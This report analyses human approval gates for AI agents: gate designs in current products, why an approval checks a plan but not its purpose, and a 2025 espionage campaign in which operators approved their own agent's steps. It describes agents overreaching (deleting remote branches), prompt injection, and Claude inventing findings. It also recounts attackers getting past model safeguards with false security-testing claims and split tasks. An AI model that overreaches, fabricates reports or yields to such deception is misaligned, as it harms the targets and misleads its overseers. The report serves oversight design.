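# Human approval gates for AI agents: checking the purpose as well as the plan

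## What approval gates are, and how a plan differs from its purpose

An approval gate is a point in a task where an AI agent must wait until someone approves. Companies that make agents put gates before steps that are hard to undo, such as sending an email, deleting files or paying for something. The person at the gate reviews the plan, meaning the steps the agent proposes to take, and approves or rejects it. Their decision doesn't cover the purpose, meaning the result somebody wants from those steps. A person with harmful aims can put the same gate on their own agent and approve every plan.

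### What happens at a gate

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a command line, an email account or a payment service. The language model at its core can only produce output, so it cannot press a button or send a message by itself. Instead, it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies details such as which page to open or what name to type in a box. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, such as a screenshot or a few lines of text, and the model then produces its next call. In one sample program that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes for developers, this loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or has responded 20 times.

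An approval gate sits between the call and its execution. Because the surrounding software runs the tools, a developer can make it hold back any call the model requests. Another of OpenAI's samples shows how little information such a check needs. The agent's task is to make a visitor badge for a person called Mira. Before the agent types or clicks, a few lines of code compare the requested operation, field and text with a short list. The code allows the agent only to enter the name Mira and click the button that creates the badge. It doesn't check who Mira is or the reason for the visit. A human approver usually has more information, but the request still consists largely of an operation, a target and some content.

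An approval gate involves a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and an approver, who gives or refuses approval. In most consumer products, one person holds both roles. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how users must judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe and appropriate while pursuing a goal of their own with it. A company can separate the roles, for instance by letting an employee set the task and a manager approve the risky steps.

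A purchase shows the whole sequence. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, lets agents buy things with a user's card. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports how it works:

1. The agent gets as far as the purchase and waits.
2. The user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, and this creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.
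4. The payment network issues a token, a stand-in card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

The approval here covers only one basket at one price. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods.

Approvals can also become outdated before the agent acts. In an OpenAI sample that opens the details of a parcel pickup, the program checks the agent's click before allowing it and again just before making it, because the page may have changed in between. Similarly, if a person approves a booking at noon and the agent completes it at three, the details may have changed by then.

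### Four forms of gate

Developers first have to decide which steps need approval. A common choice is to let the agent read freely but stop it before it changes anything. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that waits for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. Open WebUI's *Approvals, plan mode, and review* describes three settings in a chat interface for AI models. The agent can ask for approval at every tool call, only at writes and commands, or never.

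Gates come in four common forms:

- Under approval of every action, the agent stops before each step, or each step of a risky kind, and waits for a yes.
- Under approval of a whole plan, the agent first sets out the steps it intends to take, and a single yes covers them all.
- Standing rules settle the matter in advance: someone lists what the agent may always do and what it may never do, and nobody has to answer at the time.
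- An automated reviewer is a model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person.

The forms differ a good deal in how much they catch, and in how soon people stop reading what they approve.

Products mix these approaches. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, asks the user by default before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which standing rules let harmless actions, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, and an automated reviewer checks everything else. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

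An agent can continue its task after a refusal. When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. If no user can answer, the software shuts the agent down.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement. It works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. So even a product with a gate can let most actions run without a human or model reviewing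 each one.

### Tiers in a current product

Many products now adjust the approval gate to the stakes of the action. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, the agent can operate a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, users can approve each new site themselves, let ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment, need a separate confirmation even on a site the user has allowed. Users enter passwords themselves in a secure form and take over the browser when the agent gets stuck. ChatGPT may also restrict an action outright.

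An earlier OpenAI product, ChatGPT agent, separated the tiers more clearly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes confirmation, active supervision and refusal. The agent asked for confirmation before it completed a purchase or sent an email. On sensitive sites, such as a bank or an email account, it went into "Watch Mode" and paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI trained it to refuse some tasks, including gambling and transfers between financial accounts. The product is no longer available, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work.

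The supervision tier has changed most since then. The cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. For Codex, which can also operate programs on the user's own machine, OpenAI's *Computer Use* advises people to stay present for steps that involve accounts, security or payments. Users increasingly seem to have to remember to supervise actively, which the software used to enforce.

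OpenAI's *Computer use*, a separate guide for developers who build their own agents, describes a comparable scheme. The user must take over for the last step of changing a password. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message in the user's name or confirms a payment. Clear permission in the user's original request can be enough for logging in to a site or uploading a file.

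### One plan, two purposes

Suppose an employee asks an agent to query the company's customer table, write the result to a file, compress it and upload it to a file-sharing service. The employee may be moving the company to a new sales software supplier that needs the records, or may be about to join a competitor and want to take the company's customers with them.

The plan is the same in both cases. The agent runs the same query, produces the same file and sends it to the same kind of address. The permissions, which allow a step whatever its purpose, are also the same. The employee's job includes access to the table, the agent uses that access, and the company lets staff use the file-sharing service. Only the purpose differs, and it appears nowhere in the four steps.

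A gate that stops only changes would let the query in this request run at once and hold the upload for approval. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes such a default for company agents. Actions that write data need human approval, though the agent's author can configure this. Under OpenAI's guide for developers, the upload might not wait, since the employee explicitly asked for it. If the agent does ask for approval, the guide says the question should state which data will go out, who will receive it and why. But the agent's main source for the reason is the employee, and an employee who is stealing the data can falsely write "for the supplier migration".

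A company could forbid such uploads, but that would stop the migration as well as the theft.

### An agent that strays and a principal who means harm

People expect approval gates to protect against two dangers. One is an agent that departs from what its principal wants. The other is a malicious principal, a person or organisation whose purpose is harmful, so that an agent does harm by obeying.

The designs that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their programming agents concentrate on the agent that strays. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

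1. Overeager behaviour. The agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find.
2. An honest mistake. The agent misjudges how far the effects of an action reach, and treats a shared resource as if it were only a test copy.
3. Planted instructions, usually called prompt injection. Someone hides commands in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them in place of the user's.
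4. Misalignment. The model pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic's examples, adapted from a log of real incidents, are mostly small and ordinary. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Both are cases of overreach, in which the agent acts beyond what its task called for. An approver who knows the task has a fair chance of catching them, because the proposed action doesn't match the request.

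The four reasons do not include a malicious principal, which fits the feature's aim of catching dangerous actions that go against what the user intends. Anthropic's default rules flag some actions regardless of who wants them, such as sending internal data outside, but the reviewer then considers whether the user authorised the action. Codex's reviewer similarly approves nominally risky actions that the user has explicitly requested, according to Trębacz and colleagues. OpenAI also tells developers to treat what the user types as valid intent, even when it is high-risk, and never to treat text from a web page or a document as permission by itself. This rule is sensible against planted instructions, but it also means that the agent's conduct is judged safe or unsafe by what the user says.

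The risk table in the ChatGPT agent system card shows the split most clearly. OpenAI lists user confirmations as a defence against prompt injection and the agent's mistakes. When the user asks for something harmful, the table omits confirmations and lists safety training and Watch Mode, and the text adds enforcement of OpenAI's usage policies. Omitting confirmations makes sense, since the user would be confirming their own request. Watch Mode is harder to understand as a defence here, because it relies on that same user to supervise the agent.

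In the customer table example, an employee who wanted only last year's customers can stop the agent at the gate if it overreaches and prepares to upload all of them. But if the employee is stealing the table and the agent prepares to upload exactly what they asked for, there is no mismatch between the request and the plan to notice. If that employee is also the approver, they have every reason to approve the upload.

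Anyone who designs a gate, or has to judge how much safety one provides, therefore has to answer several questions. What can an approval certify if the approver sees a plan and has to guess the purpose? Who should give it when the principal may be the danger? How much should one approval cover, and in which of the four forms? What evidence would help an approver tell the migration from the theft, and what would keep that approver reading at the hundredth request of the day? Which requests belong together, given that an employee could spread the four steps over a week of separate requests? How can an organisation find out whether its gate stops anything, and how far should it rely on the gate?

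## Deciding what an approval can certify

An approval often leaves nothing behind but one word in a log. Someone who relies on that word later may read any of five claims into it:

1. The right person answered.
2. That person had the authority to approve the action.
3. The action that ran matches the one the person saw.
4. The person understood what they were approving.
5. The purpose of the action is acceptable.

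Ordinary security engineering can establish who answered an approval request, what authority they had and which request they answered. It is harder to establish whether they understood the request, and an organisation can prove all of this and still not know its purpose.

### What would establish each claim

A fingerprint scan or a signed-in account ties an answer to a person. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that controls agents' actions as they run, requires the record of each decision to include the tool and its parameters, the principal (the person the agent acts for), the principal's role, the approver's identity, the time and a cryptographic signature that anyone can check later. The record has a field for the reason behind the decision, but none for the result the principal wanted.

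An organisation establishes authority by comparing the request with its rules about who may do what. An American case shows that a person can have authority and still act for an improper purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had used a law-enforcement database for an improper purpose. *Supreme Court Narrows Reach of Federal Computer-Fraud Law* reports that the Court held, by six votes to three, that this did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the officer's duties included access to the database. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021), describes the majority's test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either has permission to enter a system, or part of it, or does not. The officer's purpose was still improper, but permission under this statute doesn't depend on purpose.

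To show that the action matches what the person saw, the software has to tie the approval to the exact details on the screen and refuse to run anything else. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) discusses this under the names effect binding and trusted rendering. Both matter, because binding the approval proves little if the agent can influence how the screen describes the action.

An approver's click cannot show that they understood the request. To check that, an organisation would have to ask approvers what they expect to happen, or test them with requests to which it already knows the right answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, the "intent gap". A signature shows that someone's key delegated authority to an agent, but not that the person intended the particular step the agent later took. The gap is widest when a person approves a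 broad goal and one agent passes the work on to another. More cryptography cannot close the gap, but the paper names two measures that could: asking the person again before consequential actions, or proving formally that a step falls within the original instruction.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a system cannot verify a user's intent. It can check whether an action follows the rules and get a yes or a no, but it can only estimate whether the action does what the user wanted, because nobody can observe the user's mind, even afterwards. The paper criticises Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google, on this ground. It recommends that systems report a pass or fail for the rules and a separate, openly uncertain score for intent.

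These proposals would all bring the agent's actions closer to what its principal wants, which does not help if the principal wants something harmful. Suppose the employee in the customer table example is stealing the table and approves the upload. The right person gave the approval and had the authority to do so, and the file that left the company was the one shown on the screen. The employee also fully understood the action, perhaps better than an honest colleague who approves requests out of habit.

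A manager's approval doesn't by itself confirm the purpose of an upload. The manager can be the right person, have the authority, see the exact upload and understand everything on the screen, and still wrongly believe that a migration is taking place. Identity, authority, matching and understanding all concern the link between a person and an action, whereas purpose depends on what happens after the action, often outside any system the company controls.

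### A theory of what an action is for

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, offer an exact definition of purpose, under which an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. They were writing about privacy rules, such as the American rule that lets hospital staff use medical records for treatment but not for gossip.

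An action can be for a purpose even if the plan fails. A doctor who orders a test that finds nothing still ordered it for diagnosis. The action doesn't have to be necessary either. If a specialist's opinion and an MRI scan would serve equally well, neither is necessary, but whichever one the doctor picks is for diagnosis. The action does have to contribute something, however. Tschantz and colleagues call a step redundant if the rest of the plan would serve the purpose just as well without it.

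They express this with a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- a set of states *s*, the situations a person can be in
- a set of actions *a*
- *t*(*s*, *a*), the probabilities of the possible next states after action *a* in state *s*
- *r*(*s*, *a*), the reward, a number for how well that action in that state serves the purpose
- γ, a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

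Each purpose has its own reward function, while the states, actions and probabilities stay the same. A strategy σ assigns one action to every state. Its value in a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of whatever comes next:

V(*s*) = *r*(*s*, σ(*s*)) + γ × Σ *t*(*s*, σ(*s*))(*s*′) × V(*s*′)

The sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. A strategy is optimal if no other strategy has a higher value in any state.

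An optimal strategy can still include pointless steps after the person has collected all the rewards, because such steps don't lower the total reward in the model. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called Stop, which earns no reward and ends all activity. They then discard any optimal strategy that does more before stopping than another optimal strategy would. An action is for a purpose if it belongs to one of the remaining strategies.

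Most people seem to use the word in a similar way. Tschantz and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them 50 cents each. Participants read four short stories about a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with an outside specialist, under a policy that allows such sharing only for treatment. The stories differed in the case worker's goal and in whether the treatment succeeded. The researchers received 207 completed surveys and excluded 20 people who had got two or more factual questions about the stories wrong. The other 187 answered as follows when asked whether the case worker had obeyed the policy:

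| Case worker's goal | Treatment succeeded? | Obeyed | Did not obey | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Yes | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Treat the patient | No | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Reduce costs | Yes | 24% | 71% | 5% |
| Reduce costs | No | 17% | 79% | 5% |

The goal mattered far more than the outcome, although about a quarter of participants counted a good result as compliance even when the goal was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the stories may have prompted people to think about plans by mentioning them outright. A bigger limitation for approval gates is that the stories also state the case worker's goal, while an approver has no narrator to reveal the agent's goal.

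### The physician's X-ray

The main example in the paper shows what a reviewer can work out when nobody states the goal. A hospital physician also owns a private practice that has a new technique for finding bone damage in X-ray images. The physician X-rays a patient and sends the record to that practice. The hospital allows this only for treatment, but the physician could be doing it for profit.

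In the model, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it is unclear, and the physician must send it to the practice, whose test leads to a diagnosis with probability 0.8. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12 for treatment. Taking and sending the image earn nothing. Tschantz and colleagues do not specify a discount factor, so this report uses 0.9 as an illustration.

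The calculation runs backwards from the diagnosis:

- With a clear image, diagnosing at once is worth 12. Sending the image first delays the diagnosis by a step and lowers its value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.
- With an unclear image, sending it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, and nothing else leads to a diagnosis.
- Taking the X-ray in the first place is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 8.64), or about 10.5.

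A physician who plans only for treatment will therefore take the X-ray, diagnose from a clear image, send an unclear one, and stop after the diagnosis.

An auditor can compare this strategy with the hospital's log. If the log shows that the image was clear and the physician sent it anyway, the auditor has found a violation, because the behaviour doesn't fit treatment. If it shows an unclear image, a referral and then a diagnosis, the behaviour fits, but this doesn't prove that treatment was the purpose, since another purpose might lead to the same steps. Tschantz, Datta and Wing wrote in an earlier version, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), that "the auditor can never be sure of the purposes behind an action".

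A reviewer can therefore show that behaviour does not fit the allowed purpose, but a fit does not establish that purpose. A later paper by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, gives an example from advertising. An advertising network has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 7 with everybody. If half the visitors are women, a network that ignores gender can expect only 6 from either of the first two, so it should show everyone the third. If it shows women the one they prefer, an auditor can tell that it used gender. If it shows everyone the third, it has complied in what the paper calls the behaviourist sense. Compliance in the cognitive sense would mean that the network planned without using gender, and an auditor cannot examine that.

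### A second motive for the same steps

Tschantz and colleagues then give the physician a different reward function. For profit, every referral to the private practice earns 9, whether the image was clear or not, and nothing else earns anything. They write that the whole treatment strategy is optimal for profit too, so a physician who cares only about money could follow it and never be caught. With the rewards they give, this appears to be a mistake:

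| Situation and action | Value for treatment | Value for profit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear image: diagnose at once | 12 | 0 |
| Clear image: send to the practice | 10.8 | 9 |
| Unclear image: send to the practice | 8.64 | 9 |
| After a successful test at the practice: diagnose | 12 | 0 |

A physician who wants only profit would send every image, including the clear ones. At the start, that strategy is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The treatment strategy produces a referral only one time in ten, so it is worth 0.81 in profit. The longer technical report, *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (2012), gives a step-by-step test. Each action must have the highest value available in its state, and any action except stopping must be worth more than zero. For profit, diagnosing from a clear image fails both conditions. Diagnosing after a referral is worth nothing,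 so it is redundant.

The two purposes do share their first steps. When the image is unclear, both physicians take the X-ray and send it to the practice. An approver has to decide before the referral, so they cannot tell from these steps which purpose the physician has. An auditor who reviews the whole case has more evidence.

The physician may also want profit without getting caught. Imitating the treatment strategy then makes sense, even though it means giving up nine tenths of the profit. So even a review that cannot detect a bad purpose can make pursuing that purpose less rewarding.

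When a rule forbids a purpose, the asymmetry helps the reviewer, because in the model a person whose behaviour doesn't fit that purpose has obeyed the rule. An approval could therefore, in principle, certify that a plan is no use for one particular harm. But this can easily go wrong, as in the physician example. A physician who makes a referral for profit and then adds a diagnosis for appearances has taken a step that earns no profit, so the strict test would clear them.

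Making the harm impossible is safer than looking for signs that the plan would be a poor way to cause it. For instance, the agent could encrypt the customer table so that only the new supplier can open it. The employee then couldn't use that upload to take the table to a competitor, whatever they intended.

### Doing the right things for the wrong reasons

Tschantz and colleagues do not think the asymmetry matters much. They argue that if the behaviour fits the allowed purpose, the person is at worst "still doing the right things even if for the wrong reasons".

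This is a good reply in the physician's case. A patient with an unclear X-ray needs the extra test and gets it, even if the physician is thinking about the fee. The audit also discourages the physician from sending clear images, which would expose patients' records for no medical benefit.

The reply works because the harm the hospital wants to prevent lies in the steps under review. In the customer table example, the harm comes after the agent's steps. Those four steps are right for a migration, but they are also what a thief needs. The damage begins when the employee opens the file at the competitor's office, where no gate on the company's agent applies. Similarly, someone who asks an agent to find out where a person lives and when they leave for work may be planning a surprise visit or an assault.

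Before relying on this reply, a designer should ask what someone could do with the result of the approved steps without further approval. If they could do serious harm, good behaviour up to that point offers little protection.

### What an identical plan does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in numbers:

odds of a harmful purpose after seeing the plan = odds before × likelihood ratio

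The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely an observation is under a harmful purpose as under an honest one. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests to upload the customer table is a theft. If thieves and honest employees always produce the same plan, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability of theft remains 1 in 1,000 however long the approver studies the plan.

When the plans for a theft and a migration are identical, an approver who sees only the plan can refuse more requests but cannot tell which are thefts. Refusing a tenth of these requests would, on average, stop a tenth of the thefts and a tenth of the migrations. To tell them apart, the approver needs evidence from outside the plan. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability of theft to about 1 in 100, and one with a ratio of 100 would raise it to about 1 in 11.

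The formula also shows how much weight to give a misfit. In the physician model, someone planning for treatment never sends a clear image, so a single clear image rules out treatment as the purpose. Real people are less consistent, and Tschantz and colleagues concede that their model holds people to unrealistically high standards of planning. Suppose honest physicians send one clear image in 50 out of caution, while profit-seekers send all of them. The likelihood ratio is then 50, and one clear image raises a suspicion of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 21. That is enough reason to ask the physician a question but hardly enough to make an accusation.

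In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) measure how much an observer can learn about a person's goal, on average, by watching what happens. They call this goal revelation, and it is zero if the person acts the same way whatever the goal. They distinguish two reasons a goal can stay hidden: different goals may lead to the same behaviour, or different behaviour may look the same to the observer.

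When two different plans look the same to the approver, the gate's designer can help by showing more detail. If the screen shows only "upload to file-sharing service", adding the full account name may distinguish the supplier's account from the thief's. But if both use the same account, more detail about the plan won't help the approver tell them apart.

### Where to put the gate

Designers can also change the task so that honest and harmful plans diverge sooner. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) ask how long someone can act before their goal becomes clear, and how to change the surroundings to shorten that time.

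Their measure is worst case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps that can begin both an optimal plan for one goal and an optimal plan for another. A high number is bad for the observer. In their example, passengers enter an airport hall with domestic flights on one side and international flights on the other. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the measure is 4. A single barrier in front of the entrance forces everyone to turn immediately, which lowers the measure to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either side.

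The same measure applies to the customer table. Suppose the new supplier receives files at its own address, while a thief would send the table to a private account. The agent queries, writes and compresses the data in the same way for both purposes, and only the upload differs, so the measure is 3. An approver who sees only the first three steps cannot tell the migration from the theft. A company that wants just one gate should put it immediately before the upload and show the address. More generally, a gate can help only if it shows the approver something that differs between the purposes while the harm can still be prevented.

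*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) makes a similar point about an observer who can place only one monitor and has to tell two goals apart. A good spot is one that a person heading for the first goal will probably pass and a person heading for the other will not. If the monitor doesn't detect the person, that is evidence for the other goal.

The company can do better by making the employee declare the destination before the agent starts. The two plans then differ from the first step, and the measure falls to 0. The approver can check the address before the agent copies any records. The software must also block uploads to any other address, or a thief can declare the supplier's address and change it later.

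Honest employees can also make their purposes easier to recognise. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) studies how to choose plans that let an observer distinguish the true goal from the alternatives, giving the early steps more weight if necessary. In a migration, the agent could upload the table directly to the supplier's import page instead of using a general shared folder. Once honest employees do this routinely, a request to use the shared folder becomes somewhat suspicious.

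Redesign doesn't always help, though. Keren and colleagues tried it on four sets of planning problems, without making any goal harder to reach. With a 30-minute limit per problem, their better method lowered the measure in 9% to 47% of cases, depending on the set. A company willing to inconvenience honest users has more options, such as banning the shared folder.

The 2014 paper also assumes that people take the most efficient route and that the observer sees every step. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, relax both assumptions. If passengers may take up to two steps more than necessary, the measure in the airport rises from 4 to 6, and the single barrier no longer helps; three barriers are needed to bring the measure back to 0. If the observer cannot see some steps, a passenger can also hide their goal for longer, and a well-placed sensor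 may be a better remedy than a barrier.

A malicious principal poses a harder problem. A thief who knows about the gate will choose the plan that looks most like a migration, but most of this research concerns people who don't change their behaviour to mislead the observer. The 2019 paper focuses on such people, although its allowance for detours also covers someone who takes a few extra steps to hide their goal. *WoRD* (2026), a method for recognising where a moving agent is heading, assumes that the agent acts as if nobody were watching.

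The same tools can also help people hide their goals. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Fraga Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) gives the example of a grid in which an agent's first move can reveal its destination. Removing four possible moves forces the agent to take four steps before an observer can learn where it is going. An employee who sets up an agent's workflow may be able to do something similar, for instance by sending all files through one folder, whoever they are for.

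If the migration and the theft both use that folder, their plans share all four steps. Keren and colleagues prove that the shared opening of two plans can be as long as the shorter plan, but no longer. In that case, declaring the destination first doesn't reveal the purpose, because an honest employee and a thief would give the same address. Moving the gate doesn't help either, since the purposes diverge only after the agent has finished.

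## Choosing who approves, and the case of a malicious principal

If the employee who wants to upload the customer table also approves the upload, the gate won't stop that employee from stealing it. In 2025 a group of spies ran their agents this way. They approved the major steps themselves, which helped their operation.

### Spies who approved their own agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

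Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and then, at what Anthropic calls "authorization gates", approved the move from surveying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to get further into its network, and the final choice of which data to take. In a shorter account on its website, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

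Anthropic gives example timings for two parts of the operation:

| Part of the operation | Agent's time | Person's time | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved which data to take |

In both examples, the person spent at most one minute for every six that the agent worked.

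The gates worked as a designer would want. Claude wrote up its findings for review, and somebody with authority over the operation decided whether it could continue. The operators needed this check because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance reporting credentials that didn't work. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that after Claude first surveyed a target, it did not continue until a person had reviewed the results. Klein thinks the same work would have taken a team of about ten people.

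So the approvals protected the spies from an agent that might depart from their instructions, but they didn't protect the victims, because the approvers wanted the intrusions to succeed. A law requiring human approval before every serious step would probably have changed little, since the group already worked in much that way.

Anthropic, the model's provider, ran the check that stopped the campaign, and the group had no control over it. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they had split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. This deceived the model for long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

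The provider could also see more than anyone approving a single step. Anthropic later gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers had used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do. They differed in how they used an agent to coordinate the attack.

### What critics said about the account

Nearly everything the public knows about these approvals comes from Anthropic. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objects that the company published no indicators of compromise, the traces that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, agreed and added that existing tools could already do what Anthropic described. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and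 others it has agreements with. That helps those organisations, but outsiders still cannot check Anthropic's account.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but listed what it had left out, including "how often humans had to intervene". That omission is the most relevant one here. Anthropic selected the timings as examples, and nobody outside the company can say how typical they are.

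However, the critics mostly suspect that the AI did less than Anthropic suggests. If they are right, people supervised the agents more closely than the table indicates, and the campaign is an even clearer example of human oversight serving a harmful purpose.

### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the 2025 group's way of working. The attackers varied in how much they delegated to AI, but they kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from the findings. In a Russian espionage operation, a person made each targeting decision. A human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious intrusions.

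Attackers can also remove their approval gates when they no longer find them useful. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's investigators found an attack framework that exploited known flaws without human input. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes another case, in which attackers compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, using a system that did its own troubleshooting.

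Such cases are still a minority. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks, had 289 entries by 17 November 2026. The AI ran the attack on its own in 25, ran it semi-autonomously in 67, and assisted a human in the other 197. The list covers only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, so the true shares may differ. In any case, a malicious principal who approves their own agent's actions does so for their own benefit, and will probably stop reviewing them once the agent makes few enough mistakes.

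### Five possible approvers

A designer can choose among at least five kinds of approver. They differ in the dangers they cover, in what they know and in what they cost:

| Approver | Danger covered | What they can know | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | An agent that overreaches or makes mistakes | Their own purpose, but often not the technical effects of a step | Little delay and no loss of privacy, but no check on the principal |
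| A colleague | Also a principal who acts alone | The team's daily work, and whether a stated reason sounds true | A wait of minutes or hours, and a colleague who sees the work |
| A separate department | Also several members of one team acting together | Contracts, rules and other teams' requests, but less about daily work | A longer wait, wider access to sensitive data, and a department that can block others' work |
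| The model provider | Also a whole organisation that means harm | Patterns across sessions and accounts, but little of what happens elsewhere | Little delay if automated, but the provider has to inspect users' work and can cut off many people at once |
| The person affected | Harm to that person, whoever intends it | What they have agreed to and what would hurt them | Possibly a very long wait, disclosure of the principal's plans, and a veto over legitimate actions |

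The best approver for an action is often someone who already knows a fact that helps distinguish the honest purpose from the harmful one. For the customer table, a teammate would know whether the team is changing suppliers, and the purchasing department would know whether the company has signed a contract with the new supplier.

A colleague or a separate department belongs to the same organisation as the principal, so they offer little protection if the organisation itself intends harm, and they may not know that it does. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's goal. A scientist there could have reviewed a colleague's experiment carefully, approved it in good faith and still helped to build a weapon.

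### What a provider can and cannot stop

A model provider is outside the principal's organisation, and the principal cannot overrule it. It is also the only independent party likely to see the work of a private individual who runs an agent at home. In practice, its automated filters block some requests immediately and its investigators look into suspicious accounts afterwards, but it doesn't approve each action in advance.

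A provider can often see what a user is doing without being able to tell why. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins. Their work could have led to painkillers and other medicines or to poisons. The company's filter let most of it through by design, because the filter is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably identify intent in such fields. It wants to offer the most powerful biological abilities only through programmes for vetted users, and to keep enough data to notice misuse.

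Even a correct decision to block a principal may only send them elsewhere. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggest that the campaign went ahead without the model's help in planning it.

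Bans also come too late for software that already exists. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform that covered roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the service was running the platform on its own computers with a local model, so the ban only stopped further development.

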